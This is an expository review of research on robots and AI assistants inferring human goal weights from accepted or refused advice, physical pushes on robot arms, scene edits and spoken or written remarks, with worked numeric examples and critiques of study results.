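In Experiment 2, only people's impression of their own performance improved significantly, although *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024), a University of Michigan news item about the study, reported that trust and team performance improve when a robot adapts. The measured score was 5.7 points higher with the adopting robot than with the one that never learned. Scores varied widely between people, with standard deviations of 14 to 19 points, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a real gain of a few points.

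In the 2024 chapter's explanation, participants could usually decide for themselves because the screen showed the chance of a threat and the search time with and without the vehicle. According to Bhat and colleagues, participants made very similar choices whichever robot advised them. The adopting robot had learned to recommend what they would have done anyway, which made the work feel easier without changing the outcome much.

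This explanation is hard to reconcile with the robot's model of trust. If people followed advice with a probability equal to their trust, different advice should have led to noticeably different choices. If they mostly decided for themselves, an acceptance is stronger evidence about their weights than the robot assumed. The averages do not show which is right. With the non-learning robot in Experiment 2, people accepted 70 percent of the advice. They could have decided everything themselves and agreed 70 percent of the time, or followed blindly 42 percent of the time and agreed with about half of the rest. The researchers could separate the two accounts by occasionally having the robot give random advice, or by asking people to choose before they see the recommendation.

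The experiment's conditions also made an effect on trust easier to show. In the chapter's simulations, a mismatch between the person's weights and the robot's reduced trust only slightly when the chance of a threat was 30 percent, but greatly when it was 70 percent. In the experiment, 57.5 percent of the buildings held a threat. On a safer mission, a robot might gain little trust by learning the person's weights, although a mismatch could still waste much of a hurried person's time.

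A robot can lose a person's trust even when their weights match exactly. In one simulated case, both the person and the robot were extremely cautious, so the robot recommended the vehicle almost everywhere. That advice was right on average by the person's own weights. But when threats were rare, most buildings were empty, and trust fell because the simulated person judged the advice by what they found inside. Bhat and colleagues suggest that a robot might do better with weights somewhere between its own and the person's. They also argue that a person's weights may not be the best ones for the team's task. The experiments could not test this because they scored each mission by the participant's own weights. A commander responsible for the soldier's safety might want missions scored differently.

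### When priorities change during the mission

The learning rule assumes that the weights stay the same from the first building to the last. But people may take more risks when time is running out, according to the University of Michigan's news item. Bhat said the team's next step was to drop the assumption.

A robot that assumes fixed weights becomes slow to detect a change because it gives old choices as much influence as new ones. Suppose that after 20 buildings, the robot in the earlier example puts the odds at 1,024 to 1 that the person is health-minded. Five refusals of direct entry are enough to produce these odds, if we ignore the acceptances. The person then becomes time-minded, but the robot keeps recommending the vehicle. With trust at 0.7, the person still accepts 76 percent of the time, and each acceptance slightly strengthens the outdated belief. Each refusal weakens it by a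 larger amount, but there are few refusals. On average, the odds would take about 40 more buildings to return to even, and only 20 remain in the mission.

Distrust would speed this up. If the bad advice quickly reduced trust to 0.3, and the robot knew it, the person would refuse more than half the time, and the odds would be even after about 14 buildings. A more trusting person gets outdated advice for longer because they accept advice they disagree with, which makes the change harder for the robot to detect.

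A simple remedy is to make earlier choices count for less. Before each building, the robot can assume a 5 percent chance that the person's priorities have been reset and are now equally likely to be either kind, so it is never more than 97.5 percent sure before it sees the next choice. If the person in the example refuses at the first building after the change and at every fourth one after that, the robot considers them more likely time-minded at the ninth building instead of the fortieth. But it also overreacts when nothing has changed. If a health-minded person refused the vehicle three times in a row for some unrelated reason, the robot would consider them more likely time-minded. The scouts have the same strength and weakness because their learning rate is fixed.

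If people change their priorities for a predictable reason, the robot can do better by learning that reason. *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) made the weights depend on the state of the mission. A person might, for example, give health a weight of 0.8 with 20 minutes left and 0.4 with two. The robot could then change its advice as time runs out, without waiting for the person to refuse it. Unlike a constant weight, a state-dependent weight can also reflect that losing five health points matters more to a soldier with ten left than to one with a hundred.

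Letting the weights vary with health and remaining time gives the robot more to learn. If it distinguished four levels of each, it would have to estimate 16 weights from 40 choices, and it would never see many of the combinations. The researchers therefore learned the rule from people on Mechanical Turk, not from each user during the mission. In simulation, trust and performance were better with this rule than with constant weights, especially when the missions passed through more of the possible states. However, the researchers had set the threat levels to bring out a difference between the robots, and they have not yet tested the method with people carrying out the mission.

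The 2024 chapter cites some evidence from real users. In a study by Natarajan and colleagues, people trusted automated vehicles more when the vehicles kept adapting their driving style to the passengers' changing preferences.

People's behaviour can also change while their priorities stay the same, because they are getting better at the task. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning to act well in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. In one of their models, the person's average reward approaches that of the best fixed strategy over time. In another, the person gradually settles into Boltzmann choices. For each model, they prove guarantees for some inference methods, or prove that no such guarantee is possible.

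A player might enter the early buildings directly, then start sending for the vehicle after three injuries. They may have come to care more about health as it ran low, or they may have cared all along and underestimated the danger. The robot should recommend the vehicle in either case, but it should expect different choices in the next mission. If the player's priorities shifted with their health, they will probably enter directly again once their health is restored. If they have learned how dangerous the buildings are, they will want the vehicle from the first building.

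## Pushing a robot arm: learning from physical corrections

When a person accepts or refuses advice, the robot learns only which of two options they preferred. A push on a moving robot arm also has a direction and a force, and it comes while the robot can still change the rest of the movement. Most robots don't use this information. Under impedance control, the most common method for robots that people may touch, the arm behaves as if a spring and a damper held it to its planned path. It gives way when someone pushes it, which keeps the person safe, and returns to the path when they let go. If the robot is carrying a mug too high above the table, the person has to hold the arm down the whole way.

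Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argued in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017) that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong. The push is then evidence that the robot's goal weights are wrong, so the robot should change them and replan the rest of the movement. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues combined this work with a 2018 follow-up and added simulations.

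### From a push to new weights

The robot starts by planning the path that scores best under its current weights. When the person pushes, it first estimates the path they would have preferred. The push acts at one moment, but someone who wants the mug lower rarely wants it lower for just that moment. The robot therefore bends the whole path:

preferred path = planned path + μ × A⁻¹ × push

The number μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A links each point to its neighbours, so the path bends like an elastic band with fixed ends. With the matrix from the 2021 experiments, a push that lowers the arm by 10 centimetres halfway along the path also lowers the one-quarter and three-quarter points by about 5 centimetres.

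The robot then compares the features of the two paths and shifts the weights in proportion to the difference:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of preferred path − features of planned path)

Here α is the learning rate, set to 0.5 in this example. Suppose the robot has two goals, keeping the mug level and staying close to the table, and measures each from 0 to 1. The person pushes the arm straight down.

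| | Level | Close to the table |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Preferred path | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Old weights | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| New weights | 0.5 | 0.3 |

These weights do not have to sum to 1, because the researchers fix the weight on a third feature, path length, and the other weights are relative to it.

The robot now plans a lower path and follows it until the next push. Because the weights apply everywhere, a push away from one obstacle also makes the robot keep its distance from the next one. A robot that only followed the bent path would not do this. In a simulation where the person did not want coffee carried over a laptop, the learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections, while a robot that only bent its path needed more corrections and more effort from the person.

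Unlike the scouts, which learned little from an answer they had expected, the arm always changes its weights by the same amount for a given change in features, even if it expected the correction. It stops learning only when the person is satisfied and stops pushing.

Despite the title of the 2021 paper, this robot interprets pushes literally. Its model assumes that the person chooses a push as if the robot will know the true weights immediately afterwards, so it doesn't allow for someone who exaggerates a push to teach the robot. Losey and colleagues note that a CIRL game would describe the situation most generally.

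### Shortcuts that save time

To solve the problem exactly, the robot would have to plan over all its possible beliefs about the weights, which takes far too long for a moving arm. Bajcsy and colleagues used several approximations to make the problem manageable.

The robot plans as if it will learn the true weights at the next moment, so it never moves in a particular way just to see whether the person objects, and it never relies on the person to guide its arm. It keeps only the most probable set of weights rather than a full probability distribution over them. It also scores whole paths, which standard software can optimize quickly, instead of calculating the value of every joint movement in every position.

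The last approximation simplifies the Boltzmann model, which requires a sum over every correction the person could have made. The robot replaces this sum with the score of its own planned path, so in effect it compares the push with only one alternative, letting the robot carry on. The update therefore needs only a subtraction.

Losey and colleagues tested how much these shortcuts hurt performance in a simulation of a point moving across a flat world. They measured regret, the value lost compared with the best path. On a normalized scale, regret was 0.62 with the shortcuts and 0.55 with a fuller calculation. Both methods assumed that the robot would know the weights at the next moment, so the test does not measure the effect of that assumption. The test also had only one unknown weight, with two possible values.

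### Ten people and three tasks

Ten people from the Berkeley community, five women and five men, all with technical backgrounds, corrected a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup. In one task the arm tilted the cup, in another it carried the cup too high, and in the third it passed over a laptop. Each person did every task twice with a robot that learned from pushes and twice with one that used only impedance control. The researchers showed participants the target path and asked them to achieve it with as little pushing as possible.

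With the learning robot, people used less force, spent less time pushing and got a movement closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for all three). They also rated this robot better on most seven-point scales.

| | Impedance control only | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| It needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| It worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

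The last difference was not significant. One participant said that a hard enough push sometimes seemed to switch the robot into another mode, after which it did things correctly.

The comparison favours the learning robot, because the other robot was designed to return to the wrong path. The learning robot also had only one weight to adjust in each task, so it could not attribute a push to the wrong goal.

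### When one push changes two things

It is hard to change only one feature of a seven-jointed arm's motion by pushing it. Suppose the person in the earlier example pushes the mug down and accidentally tilts it, so that the level feature of the preferred path is 0.7 instead of 0.9. The robot then lowers its weight on keeping the mug level from 0.5 to 0.4, as if the person cared less about spills. The person has to push again to correct this.

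The remedy Losey and colleagues describe is to assume that each push is meant to change one feature. Ideally, the robot would work out how adjusting each weight would alter its best path, then find which alteration most resembles the push. That is too slow, so the robot assumes that changing a weight mainly affects that weight's own feature. It then updates only the weight of the feature that changed most.

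| | Level | Close to the table |
|---|---|---|
| Change in features | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Old weights | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| New weights, all features | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| New weights, one feature | 0.5 | 0.3 |

This goes a little beyond a literal reading, because the robot considers what the person was trying to do and discards the rest.

A simulated person who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards their own body had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps with the full update and 3.56 with the one-feature rule. The two rules gave the same result when the simulated person pushed perfectly.

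Twelve people then tried both rules on the real arm. In one task only the height of the cup was wrong, and in the other both its height and its angle were wrong. The table compares the one-feature rule with the full update at the end of the movement.

| What the robot had learned | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights overall | No significant difference | Better |
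| Cup angle | Better | Better |
| Cup height | Worse | Better |

The one-feature rule also led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what the robot had learned. But the rule made no significant overall difference to the quality of the movement the arm carried out, the time people spent pushing, or the force they used.

The poor result for height probably comes from pushes in which the unintended change was larger than the intended one. If a push brings the mug closer to the table by 0.2 but makes it less level by 0.3, the one-feature rule lowers the level weight to 0.35 and leaves the weight on closeness to the table unchanged. The full update also wrongly lowers the level weight, but it raises the closeness weight to 0.2. Picking the wrong feature matters less when both weights are wrong, because whichever feature the robot picks probably needs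 correcting anyway.

Participants knew which rule the robot was using and how it worked, although nobody told them how to push. Some may have corrected one thing at a time because they knew the robot could learn only one, so part of the benefit may come from better teaching.

Both rules treat each push as independent. If someone pushes the mug down and then twists it back to level, the twist corrects a side effect of the first push, but the robot takes it as new evidence about the mug's angle. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) extends the approach by interpreting connected pushes together.

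### When the robot lacks the right feature

Neither rule helps if the person cares about something outside the robot's features. Suppose the robot's only feature is the distance to the table, and someone twists the mug to keep it upright. The twist also moves the mug slightly up or down, so the robot changes its weight on that distance. In an example on a real arm, this made the robot's path oscillate.

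Keeping a full belief would not solve the problem. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) explain in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that such a robot still only works out which of its hypotheses is right and does not account for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

A robot can detect a missing feature by estimating the rationality coefficient β, which most methods fix in advance. β measures how reliable the person looks under a given set of weights, so it is high when those weights explain what the person did. A low β for every set of weights suggests that the robot lacks a relevant feature.

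*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) first tested this with full demonstrations, where the robot has time to calculate. The robot kept a probability for every combination of 19 sets of weights and nine values of β. Twelve people guided its arm from a shelf to a table. In one task they avoided a laptop, a goal the robot's model included, and ten of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to assign high probability to the right weights. In another they kept the cup away from their bodies, a goal the model lacked, and the robot spread its probability across all the weights at the lowest values of β.

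This takes too long for a push, so the robot uses a quicker test. It finds the gentlest push that would have changed its known features in the same way, and compares the effort:

β = k / (2λ × (effort of actual push − effort of gentlest push))

Effort is the force squared, k is the number of forces the person can apply independently, and λ is a constant. Suppose the robot's model includes only the distance to the table. A person pushes down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 1, for a total effort of 10. Pushing straight down would have changed the distance by the same amount with an effort of 9, so the unexplained effort is 1. If the sideways force is 4, the total is 25 and the unexplained effort is 16, so β is one-sixteenth as large.

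The robot then converts β into a probability *p* that its features explain the push. For this it needs a set of earlier pushes for which the researchers knew the answer. The probability scales the update:

new weights = old weights + α × *p* × (features of preferred path − features of planned path)

The robot learns as before when *p* is 1 and ignores the push when *p* is 0. It estimates β separately for each feature because people often change several features by accident.

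In a study with 12 people, the arm carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle, and in half the tasks the robot lacked the feature that people were trying to correct. In those tasks, the robot's movement was significantly closer to the desired one when it estimated β than when β was fixed (p = 0.001). When the robot had the right feature, the two methods performed about equally well. People noticed less unintended learning when the robot estimated β, but they did not feel that it understood them better or completed the task better. This makes sense, because the robot avoided learning something false but still did not learn what they wanted.

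The arm was also slightly less responsive than the theory requires. Ideally, it would have processed pushes 60 times a second, but planning a new path took longer than a sixtieth of a second, and the arm ignored further pushes until the path was ready.

The test can fail to detect that the robot's model lacks a feature the person cares about. When people started from a different position, some of the paths that kept the cup away from their bodies also stayed clear of the laptop, so the robot confidently concluded that they cared about the laptop. More varied demonstrations reduced its confidence, but a single push can't provide that variety.

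A low β can also occur because the person is clumsy or because the Boltzmann model describes them badly. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the distance from the table along the whole path, so by that measure the best path dropped to the table immediately. Ordinary movements therefore looked like noise, and the robot found the right weights only when it used all 12 demonstrations together.

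Ignoring a push is also a limited response. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with a person could instead stop and ask for clarification.

### When people push and when they do not

Designers of robots that learn from corrections usually assume that people intervene when the robot is about to make a mistake and otherwise leave it alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested this assumption with 60 people. Each supervised a robot arm as it made 64 attempts to place coloured shapes into holes of the same colour.

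The arm headed for the right hole 25 percent of the time for half the participants and 75 percent of the time for the other half. The researchers also varied its path, which was either short and efficient, legible (exaggerated to reveal the target early), or illegible (heading towards the wrong targets first). Each of the six combinations had ten participants. They believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but the robot was following a script.

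Wang and colleagues report that people corrected the more competent robot earlier. The researchers had expected people to trust it and correct it later. With legible movements, people stepped in with 16 percent of the path left if the robot was competent and 4 percent if it was not. With efficient movements, the figures were 14 and 5 percent. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and intervene as soon as something seems wrong, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

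They also report that people missed more of the less competent robot's failures and made more unnecessary corrections to the competent one. However, these figures are inconsistent with each other.

| | Right 25% of the time | Right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Share of uncorrected attempts that were failures, as reported | 4% | 7% |
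| The same share, calculated from the first two rows | 26% | 1% |

The less competent robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts. If people did not correct 11.3 percent of those and left nearly all 16 successes alone, about five of the 21 uncorrected attempts would have been failures. That is about 24 percent, far more than 4 percent. Averaging over individual people could change these shares somewhat, but not enough to explain the difference.

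If the labels of the two groups in the first two rows are swapped, the calculated shares become 9 and 4 percent. The published values, with their labels also swapped, are 7 and 4 percent. The paper may therefore have swapped the groups in this analysis. In that case, people missed more failures by the competent robot and corrected the poor one needlessly, as Wang and colleagues had predicted. The timing results could have the same problem, but the published numbers are not enough to check.

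A robot should take its track record into account when it interprets a person's silence. A failure that the person misses is especially harmful if the robot treats silence as approval. Under Bajcsy and colleagues' update rule, the robot learns nothing from silence, so an unnecessary push changes its weights but a missed correction does not.

Legible movements did not significantly improve people's judgement of whether a correction was needed. With only ten people in each combination, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

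Harder pushes tended to be slightly more precise, which supports the common assumption that people trade off precision against effort. The relationship was weak, and for the less competent robot it was even weaker when its movements were legible instead of efficient (p = 0.0075). The analyses of timing and effort treat about 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

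### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Someone who drags a robot arm away from a laptop may also drag it away from the edge of the table, lengthen its path and change its posture. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, October 2026) proposes letting the person move the laptop instead. The robot replays the same movement while the person rearranges the scene until the movement is acceptable. Since the arm's movement stays the same, neither its posture nor the length of its path can explain why the movement became acceptable.

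An edit can also express preferences that a push cannot. For example, a person may want the robot to keep a cup away from a laptop. This preference concerns the distance between two objects, which moving the arm does not change. The person could also express it in speech, but the robot would have to understand the sentence.

The method builds on Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), which teaches a robot a feature it lacks. In FERL, a person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from above a laptop to a spot far from it. A neural network then learns a feature whose value falls along this route, or "trace". Ngui and colleagues add traces in which the objects move, recorded in a virtual scene where a bad position cannot break anything.

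They compared FERL with two designs of their own. The relational model receives ready-made measurements of where each object is relative to the robot's hand, along with properties such as whether a cup is open. The graph model, which has two versions, works out the relations between objects itself.

| What the robot had to learn | Traces that moved the arm | Traces that moved objects |
|---|---|---|
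| Avoid the laptop | All models learned it | Only the relational model learned it as well as from arm traces |
| Avoid the laptop but not the cup beside it | No model connected the feature with the laptop itself | The relational model came close |

With traces that moved the laptop, the graph models marked too large an area as forbidden, and FERL lacked the information it needed about the scene.

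In a third test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The researchers used arm traces with an open cup, plus traces expressing no preference when the cup was closed. FERL treated both cups alike because it had no information about whether a cup was open. The graph models learned almost perfectly that the preference did not apply to the closed cup. The better design depends on the kind of preference a user has, which a designer may not know in advance.

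The researchers made all the traces themselves and have not yet tested whether other people find editing a scene natural. An edit can also be ambiguous. Moving a laptop away from the arm may also put it closer to the edge of the table or further from a vase, and the robot still has to work out which change mattered.

So far, the method learns what a feature is but not how much it matters. For future work, Ngui and colleagues suggest that people could move an object just far enough to make the robot's movement acceptable. Where they stop would indicate how large a detour they would accept to avoid the laptop.

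## Choosing flights and robot paths: learning from language

A person can more easily tell a robot that only the laptop matters than show this by pushing a mug away from the laptop. Usually, though, people just ask an assistant for what they want now, and the assistant has to infer the general preferences behind the request.

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, used a flight-booking game to study how an assistant can infer a person's preferences from language. A customer has a weight between −1 and 1 for each of eight flight features, such as the airline, the price and the number of stops. In every round, the customer and the assistant see three flights. At first, the customer describes the one they want. In later rounds, the assistant can ask for another description, losing 20 points, or choose alone, gaining 25 points if the choice is right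 and losing 100 if it is wrong. The customer's words should therefore help the assistant find the right flight now and choose without help later.

### The flight and the wording

A request for "the JetBlue flight" contains two kinds of evidence. It picks out a flight, so the assistant can ask which weights would make that flight the best one on offer. It also mentions the airline, although the customer might have identified the same flight by its price. Lin and colleagues' model of the customer combines the two:

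P(words | weights, flights) = α × P(words, if chosen to pick out the best flight) + (1 − α) × P(words, if chosen to describe the weights)

They set α at 0.5. For the first part, the program finds the best flight under a given set of weights and estimates which words would lead a listener to choose it. For the second, a neural network trained on customers' messages estimates what people with those weights tend to say, regardless of which flights are available. The assistant then applies Bayes' rule.

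Suppose there are only two flights, and the customer can say "the JetBlue flight" or "the cheap flight". A loyal customer puts a weight of 0.8 on flying JetBlue and 0.2 on every $200 saved. A thrifty customer reverses these weights. When customers describe their preferences, they mention each feature in proportion to its weight. The assistant considers the two types equally likely and hears "the JetBlue flight".

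| | JetBlue $300, Delta $100 | JetBlue $100, Delta $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the customer is loyal, from the flight alone | 100% | 50% |
| From the wording alone | 80% | 80% |
| From both | 90% | 65% |
| Average weight on JetBlue | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Next booking: JetBlue at $500 or Delta at $100? | JetBlue | Delta |

In the first set, only a loyal customer would want the JetBlue flight. In the second, loyal and thrifty customers would both want it, and a thrifty customer may have named the airline just to identify the flight. The same words therefore lead to different weights and, later, to different bookings.

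### What the wording added

Pairs of workers on Mechanical Turk played 813 games and produced 2,568 messages. Lin and colleagues tested their program on the 91 games with the highest scores, so the results describe pairs who communicated unusually well. After each message, the program picked one flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Evidence used | Best flight chosen |
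|---|---|
| The flight only | 52.8% |
| The wording only | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
| For comparison, three of the eight weights known exactly | 60.2% |

The wording helped most in the early rounds, because people tend to mention the features they feel most strongly about. Later, they often repeat themselves, but each new flight they ask for still gives some information about all eight features.

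Lin and colleagues also tried two versions that inferred the weights directly from the words, without calculating how likely a customer would be to say those words rather than others. These versions were right 53.6 and 52.7 percent of the time. Because both used only the wording, they are more fairly compared with 57.8 percent than with the full model's 59.1 percent, which the researchers use. By that measure, considering what the customer could have said instead improved accuracy by four to five percentage points.

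The customer in this model describes their preferences without planning how the description will change the assistant's beliefs. Adding that kind of planning did not improve the results, so an assistant can apparently learn from what a customer leaves unsaid without assuming that the customer is a skilled teacher.

### Instructions and descriptions

Lin and colleagues gave the flight and the wording equal influence for every message. A program that knew which to rely on in each round would have reached 62.9 percent. Some messages, such as "the cheaper the better", were better evidence about the flight, while others listed the customer's likes and dislikes at length.

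In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) explain when people should use instructions, which name an action, and when they should use descriptions, which give the value of a feature. In their example, a guide advises tourists who are picking mushrooms. Green is worth 2 points, blue −2, spots 1 and stripes −1, while red and solid are worth 0. Each patch has three of the nine possible kinds of mushroom, and the tourist picks one. The guide can see only the first patch.

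Suppose that patch has a spotted red mushroom, a striped red one and a striped blue one. If tourists follow the advice exactly and otherwise pick at random, they can expect these totals:

| Advice | 1 patch | 2 patches | 5 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| "Spots are worth 1" | 1.00 | 1.64 | 3.57 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −1.00 | 0.29 | 4.14 |

The instruction is useful later only if the same kind of mushroom appears again. The advice about green is useless in the first patch but best for someone who will be alone for a long time. Sumers and colleagues call the number of patches the horizon.

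In their experiment, 99 people each advised 28 tourists, who would visit one, two or four patches, by choosing messages from menus. Nearly all the participants used both instructions and descriptions, and they preferred instructions for a single patch and descriptions for longer trips.

The researchers then compared computer listeners by the average reward each would earn in a new patch. A literal listener, which learned nothing about the weights from an instruction, earned 0.79. A pragmatic listener that knew the horizon earned 0.93, and one that inferred the horizon from the message earned 0.94. Two that always assumed the same horizon earned between 0.83 and 0.91. So pragmatic inference helped with real people here, even when the listener assumed the wrong horizon, unlike in Milli and Dragan's analysis of the coloured tiles.

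The conditions were favourable because, as in the arrow experiment, people chose from a short list that the listener knew, and their only task was to help the tourist. Most of the gain came from instructions, where a literal listener can miss the most information. The model of the speaker also wrongly predicted that people would exaggerate when that would help the tourist, for instance by giving spots a value of 2, but participants regularly chose the true value.

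### Asking a robot for more or less of something

A robot can follow a remark such as "Move farther from the stove" and also learn from it how much the person cares about distance from the stove. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, tested both uses. When their simulated robot only changed its path after each remark, the path improved, but the robot sometimes cycled between good paths because it did not consider earlier remarks. Their learning method uses the whole history of remarks.

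Before it meets the user, the robot studies pairs of recorded paths with sentences that describe how they differ. A neural network represents each path and each sentence as a list of numbers, arranged so that adding a sentence to a path gives roughly the path the sentence asks for. When the user comments on a path, the robot can therefore represent an improved path without planning it. It then adjusts its reward function, which is another neural network, to make two kinds of statement more probable:

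1. The improved path is better than the one the robot showed.
2. The improved path is better than the paths that other remarks would have produced.

For both, the robot uses the Boltzmann model with two options. The second kind of statement treats unsaid remarks as evidence.

In a simplified version with plain weights, suppose the robot gives speed a weight of 1 and distance from the stove a weight of 0. The user could ask for more or less of either feature, each request would change that feature by one unit, and the learning rate is 0.5. The user says "farther from the stove".

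| | Distance from the stove | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 0 | 1 |
| After the first kind of comparison only | 0.25 | 1 |
| After both kinds | 0.58 | 0.92 |

The robot lowers the weight on speed because a person who cared so much about speed would probably have said "faster". But the user may care a great deal about speed and have said nothing because the robot was already moving at the right pace. In this simplified version, the robot cannot distinguish satisfaction from indifference. The simulated users in Yang and colleagues' tests, however, were most likely to mention a feature that was both important and far from its best value. Even so, the robot learned better from both kinds of comparison together than from either alone.

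Ten people then taught a real arm to take a spoon from its hook without passing over a pan. Each person taught it once with 20 remarks and once with 20 choices between two paths, in varying order. After every five responses, they rated the path the robot ranked highest. Over the whole session, these ratings were significantly higher with language (p < 0.05), and the survey scores were 23.9 percent higher on average.

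| People who found the method | Language | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|
| Time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Giving a remark, including typing it, took 11.3 percent less time than making a choice, partly because people had to watch only one path instead of two. But more people found choosing convenient, perhaps because they did not have to put anything into words.

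The study does not show how much the unsaid remarks contributed, because no participant taught a robot that ignored them. The robot also picked its best path from a small recorded set. It can learn only about objects that appeared in its earlier training, so a user could not have taught it to avoid a new vase.

### Language models as estimators

A large language model already knows what a vase is, so it can interpret remarks without special training on paths. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combined one with physical corrections. The user turns a car's steering wheel or moves an arm, and explains the correction aloud. In one request, GPT-4o marks which features the remark is about. In another, it suggests how far each weight should move and how confident it is. The robot then combines this with the correction:

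change in weight = (*v* × change in feature + suggested change) / (*v* / *s* + 1)

The number *v* is large when the language model's output is uncertain, so the physical correction counts for more. The number *s* is close to zero for features unrelated to the remark, which keeps their weights almost fixed.

Suppose a driver steers away from a traffic cone, raising the cone-distance feature by 0.3, but also drifts out of the lane, lowering the lane feature by 0.2. With the scaling constants set to 1 and invented answers from the language model, the weights change as follows:

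| Remark | Confidence | Suggested change for cones | Change in cone weight | Change in lane weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| "Be careful" | 0.2 | +0.4 | +0.31 | −0.19 |
| "Steer clear of the cone" | 0.9 | +1.2 | +1.19 | 0 |

The vague remark changes almost nothing, while the specific one prevents the robot from concluding that the driver cares less about lanes.

Abi Nader and colleagues report that, in simulation, their method reduces the error in the weights by more than 70 percent. Compared with physical corrections alone, the reduction was that large in two of the four driving scenes. It was 23 and 35 percent in the two busiest scenes, and 56 percent in the robot-arm task.

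Fifteen non-experts then taught a simulated car. The combined method learned weights significantly closer to the correct ones than physical corrections alone (p = 0.040) or the language model's suggestions alone (p = 0.015). Participants also found it more understandable and collaborative than physical corrections alone, though not significantly easier to use. The suggestions alone had worked almost as well as the combined method in simulation and with 12 expert users. Non-experts, however, said things like "move to the right lane", which does not correspond to any single feature, and one said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle.

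Recording each spoken correction took about one second, transcribing it took one to two seconds, and each of the two requests to the language model took 0.4 to 1.5 seconds. The total is roughly three to six seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel about 40 to 80 metres. The driver's steering takes effect immediately, so the delay matters mainly if the next cone is close.

Other projects use language only to identify which features matter, and they learn the weights from demonstrations. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model picks out the relevant features from an instruction. With simulated preferences over five features, this did at least as well as feeding the instruction directly into the reward model, which can pick up accidental patterns in the demonstrations. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken or written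 corrections to revise the list of features. This division makes sense because people can easily say "the laptop matters" but rarely say how many centimetres of detour the robot should take for it.

### Weights from words alone

Some users cannot give demonstrations or physical corrections. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) describes a system that lets people with paralysis say in their own words how an assistive robot should behave. A language model turns their comments into a decision tree, a readable set of if-then rules. In a study with ten users, the system required significantly less physical and mental effort than traditional preference methods. It works offline, so it does not have to respond during the task.

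*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces goal weights while a robot is moving. The four weights cover a short route, distance from objects, distance from people, and speed. One model describes what the robot's camera sees. Another turns the user's remarks into stored rules, such as keeping away from people in the kitchen. A third step turns the rules that apply into weights between 0 and 1. The user can read and correct the rules more easily than a list of numbers.

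On 27 scenes with weights the researchers had set by hand, the best language model was off by 0.10 on average and the worst by 0.44. In a separate study, 24 people stated preferences for pictured rooms and rated the resulting rules and explanations. They rated the rules from the better of two models 6.35 out of 7 for being easy to interpret. But they never saw a robot act on the weights, so their ratings show only that the rules sounded right.

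The researchers tested how the robot moved, with five runs per condition. When they told it to keep as far from people as possible, its average distance from them rose from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in an office and from 1.42 to 2.01 metres in a home. In the home, it also slowed from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second, although the instruction was only about distance.

The scene description took 9.6 seconds on average, the rules 5.9 and the weights 3.3. Even if the scene description is ready, a new remark takes about nine seconds to affect the weights, and the robot keeps moving with its old weights in the meantime. At its normal speed in the office, it would cover 2.1 metres of a 2.8-metre route in that time, so the method is fast enough for standing preferences but too slow for urgent warnings such as "watch out".

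### Do the language models consider what people left unsaid?

Neither system explicitly compares a remark with other possible remarks. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that people choose words to move the robot's weights towards their own. However, they consider it infeasible to model how people choose among all possible sentences, so they have the language model estimate the intended change directly. Sethuraman and colleagues also derive weights directly from rules. A language model may have learned from human conversation to consider what a speaker could have said but didn't, but neither study tests this.

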